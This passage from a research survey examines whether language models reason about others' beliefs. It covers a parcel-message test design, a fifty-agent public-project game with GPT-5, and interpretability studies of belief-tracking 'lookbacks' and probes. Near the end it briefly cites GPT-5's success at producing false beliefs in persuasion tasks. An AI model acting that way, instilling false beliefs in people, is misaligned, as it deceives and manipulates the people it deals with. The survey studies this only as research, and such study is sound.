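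4. **Changed knowledge.** The program still plays Ben, but now he misses the ten o'clock announcement and hears the one at eleven. The announcements and the scene at noon are the same as before, but Amy should now send the code.

| Shared facts | Private facts | Scripted partner | Changed knowledge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Amy sends the right fact, but the model can't do Ben's job, such as finding the locker |
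| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Amy sends the right fact, but the model playing Ben misuses her message |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The copies share a convention, such as an abbreviation, that the program doesn't understand |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Amy follows a fixed rule, such as sending the latest news |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Amy sends nothing useful, perhaps because she misunderstood the instructions |
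| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Amy chooses her message according to what Ben missed |

Comparing the third and fourth versions best isolates the use of beliefs, because they differ only in which announcement Ben heard. Poor navigation can't explain why Amy sends the right fact in one and the wrong fact in the other, and any fixed rule about which fact to send will fail in one of them. The other comparisons change several things at once. For example, sharing all the facts removes both the need to send messages and the need to think about Ben.

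The designer should therefore score the third and fourth versions as a pair and count only pairs in which Amy is right both times. An agent following a fixed rule would score zero, and one choosing at random would score 25%. Over 20 pairs with different names and facts, the random agent would get ten or more pairs right only about 1.4% of the time.

A failure could still mean that Amy forgot when Ben was out. The designer can check this by asking Amy where Ben was at ten o'clock, but should ask in a separate run, because Amy could infer from the question that his absence matters.

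Amy could also succeed by following a simpler rule, "send whatever was announced while Ben was out", without considering what he believes. Further versions could include cases where this rule fails, such as Ben sitting in the office wearing headphones, or hearing an announcement over the phone while he is out. In another version, Ben would hear both announcements and each message would reduce the score by a point, so Amy should send nothing. That version would test Wagner and colleagues' first step and identify agents that always broadcast.

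The same method works for second-order beliefs if the model plays Ben. Suppose he has missed the locker number and can either wait for a message or spend a point to ask for it. He should wait if he knows that Amy saw he was out, because she will realise that he needs the number, but he should ask if he knows that she thinks he was there. Ben knows the same things about the locker in both cases, and only Amy's belief about his knowledge differs.

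### Human baselines and judge models

People should find the parcel task easy, and testing them would show whether the instructions are clear. A human baseline is most useful when people get the same information as the model. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) came close to this in *Theory of Mind in Action*, where an agent has to interpret vague requests from a simulated person, such as "Can you get that?" They gave 52 people the same information as one version of their agent, including two worked problems. But a different version, given seven examples of step-by-step reasoning, was the one that performed about as well as people. The result therefore shows only that a model can reach the human level with extra help.

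When people serve as partners instead, the results can depend on how researchers assign them to agents. Each of Carroll and colleagues' participants played with only one kind of agent, so one kind could have done better because it happened to get better players. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with all six kinds of agent in random order. This controls for differences between people, but players may carry habits from one agent to the next.

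In the parcel task, a simple program can check which fact Amy sent. Free conversation usually needs a judge model, which can introduce its own errors. Davidson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract the agreed route from each maze conversation. They repeated the grading with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found no significant bias towards particular models. They also tried many ways of reading the coordinates and used the one most favourable to the agents. This avoids penalising unusual notation, but it could occasionally give credit to a pair of agents that never agreed on what their coordinates meant.

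Judges that decide which tasks enter a benchmark can distort it before any agent plays. Juneja and colleagues set the pass marks for their two judge models using 50 tasks they had rated by hand. This calibrates the judges to human opinion only to the extent that the other tasks resemble those 50.

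## Do models reason about beliefs or extrapolate patterns?

The parcel task can show that Amy's message depends on what Ben missed, but not how she works out what to send. She might keep a record of what he knows and consult it, or she might have learned from thousands of similar stories which message usually comes next. The two methods can give the same answers in familiar situations but differ in new ones.

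### Matching what people do, or how they do it

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind to an ambiguity in the question. A model could match people by inferring the same mental state from somebody's action (behaviour-matching) or by using the same process to infer it (computation-matching). Most of the evidence that models have theory of mind concerns behaviour-matching, and most of the evidence against it concerns computation-matching, so both sides could be right.

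A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, like the machine in Ullman's analogy that only memorises multiplications. Hu and colleagues also give the example of the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this wouldn't make the test a bad one for animals.

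Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation behind an answer, but nobody is sure what computation people use. On one theory, people have a mental model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they work backwards from an action to the most likely beliefs. On other theories, they imagine what they would do themselves, or react directly to visible cues. A language model might also track beliefs by a method that no person uses. It is easier to test whether the model tracks what each agent knows, by any method, and uses this to reach its answer.

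Riemer and colleagues define theory of mind by performance alone and think it is too strict to require that an agent represent beliefs. They note that an agent could predict people perfectly without representing anyone's beliefs, for example by relying on something that always accompanies the belief, such as whether the person was in the room. They also point to reinforcement learning, where agents that plan with an explicit model of their world can behave the same way as agents that learn directly which actions lead to reward.

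This is true of what each method can do in principle, but it doesn't show how well either one works on new cases. For example, whether Ben was in the room is a good guide to what he heard, but not if he was wearing headphones.

When a model represents beliefs explicitly, researchers can also change a belief and see how the predicted behavior changes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, not a language model, on simulated pedestrians walking among 24 places. The network estimates which places a pedestrian likes and which ones they believe are open, then predicts their destination from these estimates and their current path. When the researchers changed the estimated belief about a place to "closed", the predicted chance of the pedestrian going there fell. A comparison network had the same training on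 beliefs and preferences, but its predictions didn't have to depend on the estimates. The two networks predicted destinations about equally well, so the explicit beliefs were mainly useful for answering "what if" questions.

Different evidence bears on each view. For Riemer and colleagues, the best evidence is good play with many kinds of partner. For the view concerned with a model's computation, useful evidence includes which mistakes the model makes, whether its skill carries over to situations that look different, and what happens when researchers change its internal activity. Researchers can test whether skill carries over with AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, by training a model on scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then testing it on scenes with a hole in a barrier.

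Failures on altered stories are less conclusive than they look, because altering a story can make it harder for other reasons. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which people also did worse on versions like the one with the transparent bag, though not nearly as badly as the models.

### Fifty agents and a public project

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, designed a game to separate reasoning about others from following patterns. In each of six rounds, 50 GPT-5 agents decide at the same time whether to join a public project. Agent $i$ has a private value $\theta_i$ for the project, drawn at random between 0 and 49. Everyone sees the price $p$ of joining. If $N$ agents join, agent $i$ receives

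$$u_i = \begin{cases} \theta_i + \beta N - p & \text{if it joins} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays out} \end{cases}$$

An agent should therefore join if it expects $\theta_i + \beta N$ to exceed the price. But $N$ depends on how many people the others expect to join, which depends on what they think everyone else expects. $\beta$ sets how much $N$ matters, and Liu and colleagues used values of 0.25 (weak interdependence) and 0.75 (strong).

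In the game's equilibrium, agents join if their value is at least some cutoff $\theta^*$, and everyone correctly expects the turnout that this produces. An agent exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by joining, so

$$\theta^* + \beta\left[1 + 49\,(1 - F(\theta^*))\right] = p$$

where $F(\theta^*)$ is the probability that another agent's value is below the cutoff. Earlier prices and turnouts don't appear in the equation, so an agent that reasons its way to the equilibrium can ignore them.

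Liu and colleagues used six prices with equilibrium turnouts of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and changed only their order. The price rose steadily in one order, fell steadily in another, and jumped up and down in the other two. Of these two, the "converging" order began with the highest and lowest prices and worked inwards, while the "diverging" order began in the middle and worked outwards. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from equilibrium turnout, in participants.

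| Order of prices | Weak: no past rounds shown | Weak: last three shown | Strong: no past rounds shown | Strong: last three shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 17.2 | 6.4 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 18.7* | 8.8 |
| *Each price on its own* | 6.7 | – | 14.0 | – |

*Calculated from the paper's regression results.*

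Showing the agents six past rounds instead of three made little further difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents behave more like extrapolators than recursive reasoners, because the benefit of seeing past rounds "largely vanishes" when prices don't follow a trend.

### The diverging prices don't fit

In the diverging order, prices had no steady trend, yet history reduced the error by 81% with weak interdependence and about 53% with strong interdependence. The reductions were similar when prices rose (86% and 50%) and when they fell (76% and 63%). When Liu and colleagues discuss jumping prices, they give figures only from the converging order.

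Converging and diverging prices jump by the same amounts in opposite orders. Converging prices start with the largest jump, when agents have seen only one round, and diverging prices end with it. Agents did better with diverging prices. This suggests that they were learning how turnout depends on price, which takes a few examples, rather than extending a trend over time. That method is more sensible than assuming a trend will continue, but it is still learning from data and may not involve thinking about what anyone expects.

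The results for the second model, Qwen3-Plus, don't fit the claim well either. With weak interdependence, three past rounds reduced its error for diverging prices from 16.3 to 11.9 but slightly increased its error for falling prices, from 10.0 to 11.0.

The column for no past rounds contains better evidence of naive pattern-following. Agents that see only the current price should do equally well whatever order the prices come in, but with weak interdependence their error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2. According to an appendix, the environment announces the previous round's turnout to everyone. This may explain the variation, since an agent that relies on the last turnout will be badly wrong when the price has just jumped. With strong interdependence and jumping prices, the agents' estimates barely changed with the price, although equilibrium turnout falls by 10 with each step up in price. Liu and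 colleagues don't discuss this.

### When history is real evidence

A rational agent can ignore history only if everyone else plays the equilibrium. Riemer and colleagues made the same point about equilibrium play in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

Suppose the price is 45, interdependence is strong and the equilibrium turnout is 20. An agent that values the project at 25 should stay out, because joining as the 21st participant would give it 25 + 0.75 × 21 − 45 = −4.25. But if past turnouts have been well above equilibrium and the agent expects to be one of 30, joining gives it 25 + 0.75 × 30 − 45 = 2.5. An agent that ignored past turnouts would miss this gain because it overestimated how well the others reason.

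GPT-5 agents depart from equilibrium. When they saw each price on its own, they expected too many participants at high prices and too few at low ones. An agent can therefore learn something about the other 49 agents from past turnout.

The scoring makes this problem worse. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the gap between actual and equilibrium turnout, but the results appear to come from the agents' forecasts of turnout. The 7,800 observations match one forecast per agent per round. If the other agents depart from equilibrium, a correct forecast of their turnout counts as an error.

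Strong interdependence would also hurt an agent that learned perfectly from past turnouts. If agents act on their forecasts, a forecast error shifts turnout by about $\beta$ times its size. Forecasts that are 8 too high raise turnout by about 2 when $\beta$ is 0.25 and by about 6 when it is 0.75, so past turnouts are a good guide to the equilibrium at the lower value and a poor one at the higher. An agent that reasons recursively but stops after a few steps would show the same weakness, since each step removes three quarters of its error when $\beta$ is 0.25 but only one quarter when it is 0.75. Liu and colleagues expected extrapolation to produce this pattern, but these alternatives would produce it too.

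The experiment shows that GPT-5's forecasts depend on history, so the agents weren't simply calculating the equilibrium, but they may still have been reasoning about each other. A cleaner version would tell each agent that the other 49 players are programs that follow the equilibrium cutoff. Past turnouts would then give no extra information about what the others would do, so an agent that still followed them would be extrapolating.

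### Following a belief through a model

Some of these ambiguities disappear when researchers can look inside a model. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how three open models answer questions about simple stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob believes the bottle contains. They tell it in the prompt that characters have beliefs only about things they did or saw, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief.

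Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% of these questions right. It seems to answer them in four steps:

1. As it reads, the model gives each character, container and drink a tag for whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are all "second".
2. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together with the tag for beer.
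3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their tags to the end of the prompt. They match the ones stored at "beer", and the model retrieves the tag "first drink".
4. It uses this tag to find the word "beer", which it gives as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two retrievals a *lookback*. Copying a tag to two places lets the model leave information where it first appeared and retrieve it only if a question requires it. This is useful because the model processes the story before it receives the question.

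The best evidence for these steps comes from activation patching, which You and colleagues also used on HOPToM. The researchers took a question with the answer "coffee", the second drink in its story. They paired it with a story that used different drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. Then they copied the model's activations at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first.

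Copying activity from the model's late layers (after layer 56) changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both questions. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so this makes sense if the activity in those layers stands for "the first drink" and not for any particular word.

Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so that Bob also knows what is in the cup. The model then seems to use a third lookback. By layer 23, it has encoded this information at the added sentence. From about layer 31, the information affects the answer at the words of the question. Between those layers, patching changed the answer only when the researchers copied the activity in both places at once, as expected if the model matches two copies of a tag. Prakash and colleagues think the model fetches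 Carla's tag and adds what she did to what Bob knows, but stories with two characters can't confirm this.

### How far the lookbacks reach

These results are hard to explain as memorised answers. The names, containers and drinks come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 items, and the model finds the answer through tags that don't depend on which words they stand for. Patching also shows that the tags help cause the answer, so the models have a general procedure within these stories.

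The first two lookbacks aren't specific to beliefs, though, since a model could use the same steps to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The third is closer to theory of mind because the answer depends on what one character could see another do.

The main stories are also much simpler than the Sally-Anne test. Nobody moves or replaces anything, so each character either has a true belief or has none. All the questions are first order, and the prompt states the rules for forming beliefs. The researchers traced only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

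Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct appear to use the same steps. Many smaller models couldn't do the task reliably, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got only 31% right when the stories included sentences about who could see whom. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, the three main models still succeeded on stories without sentences about who could see whom, but none succeeded consistently when those sentences were included.

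They found signs of the same process in BigToM, a benchmark of more natural stories that includes false beliefs, but couldn't repeat all their experiments there. The tags were also in different parts of the model's internal activity than they were for the simpler stories. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses one skill for both kinds of story or learned a similar procedure for each. There is also no evidence that models chain lookbacks to handle nested beliefs, since the HOPToM experiments showed little sign of information passing from one person in the chain to the next.

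### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

Other studies look for beliefs with probes, like the one Sobotka and colleagues used in their repeated games. Prakash and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read different agents' beliefs from the models' activity, and that changing that activity substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on models that take both video and text. The short videos show two agents moving around a three-room grid, where an agent can't see through a closed door. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards could distinguish correct statements about an agent's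 belief from incorrect ones. The model's answers improved, without further training, when the researchers shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the directions identified by the probes.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) illustrates the difference with birth years. If a model uses a particular direction in its activity to represent a person's birth year, then replacing the value along that direction with the value from someone born in another decade should move the model's answer towards that decade. The paper finds that ordinary probes can favour directions that fail this kind of test.

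Steering experiments like Li and colleagues' are therefore better evidence than probes alone, but improving a model's answers doesn't prove that the researchers changed a *belief*. In the grid world, whether an agent knows about an event depends on whether a door was closed. A head that combines the state of the door with what happened behind it could be mistaken for one that represents the agent's belief. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that researchers who look inside a model still need to define theory of mind, because they have to decide what would count as finding it.

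### Why a model can do both

Lookbacks are consistent with belief tracking, at least in simple stories, because the model retrieves what a particular character did or saw. Behaviour can also be consistent with belief tracking, such as GPT-5's success at producing false beliefs in Slater and colleagues' persuasion tasks.

Other behaviour fits pattern-following better. Gemma and Qwen3 often answered a shorter question than the one they were given. Small Qwen models that had learned to answer ExploreToM's questions got worse at answering Hi-ToM's. In the public project, the order of prices affected GPT-5's forecasts even when the agents were supposed to have no history. Some errors fit neither description. In the Schelling task, for example, the tailor was wrong about what the surgeon knew, which looks like a failed attempt to track a belief.

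These findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues note that people also sometimes rely on memorised answers, since most adults remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 213 × 261. Training rewards a language model for producing the right words, whatever method it uses, so a model can learn a real procedure for tracking beliefs in some stories and a simple rule for others. For example, it may retrieve what Bob saw when the story has two characters but use a simpler rule when it has five.

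Extrapolation can also be part of good reasoning about others. Someone who has watched a partner play Rock ten times should expect Rock again, and an agent in the public project should adjust to what the other players have been doing. Extrapolation becomes a mistake when an agent knows something has changed, such as the price or what its partner has seen, and carries on as before.

Whether a model reasons about beliefs or extrapolates patterns therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and it is hard to find where a given model switches between the two. The clearest evidence so far about which method models use comes from open models released in 2024. GPT-5 has some of the best results at acting on beliefs, but outside researchers cannot trace how it does so because the model is closed.
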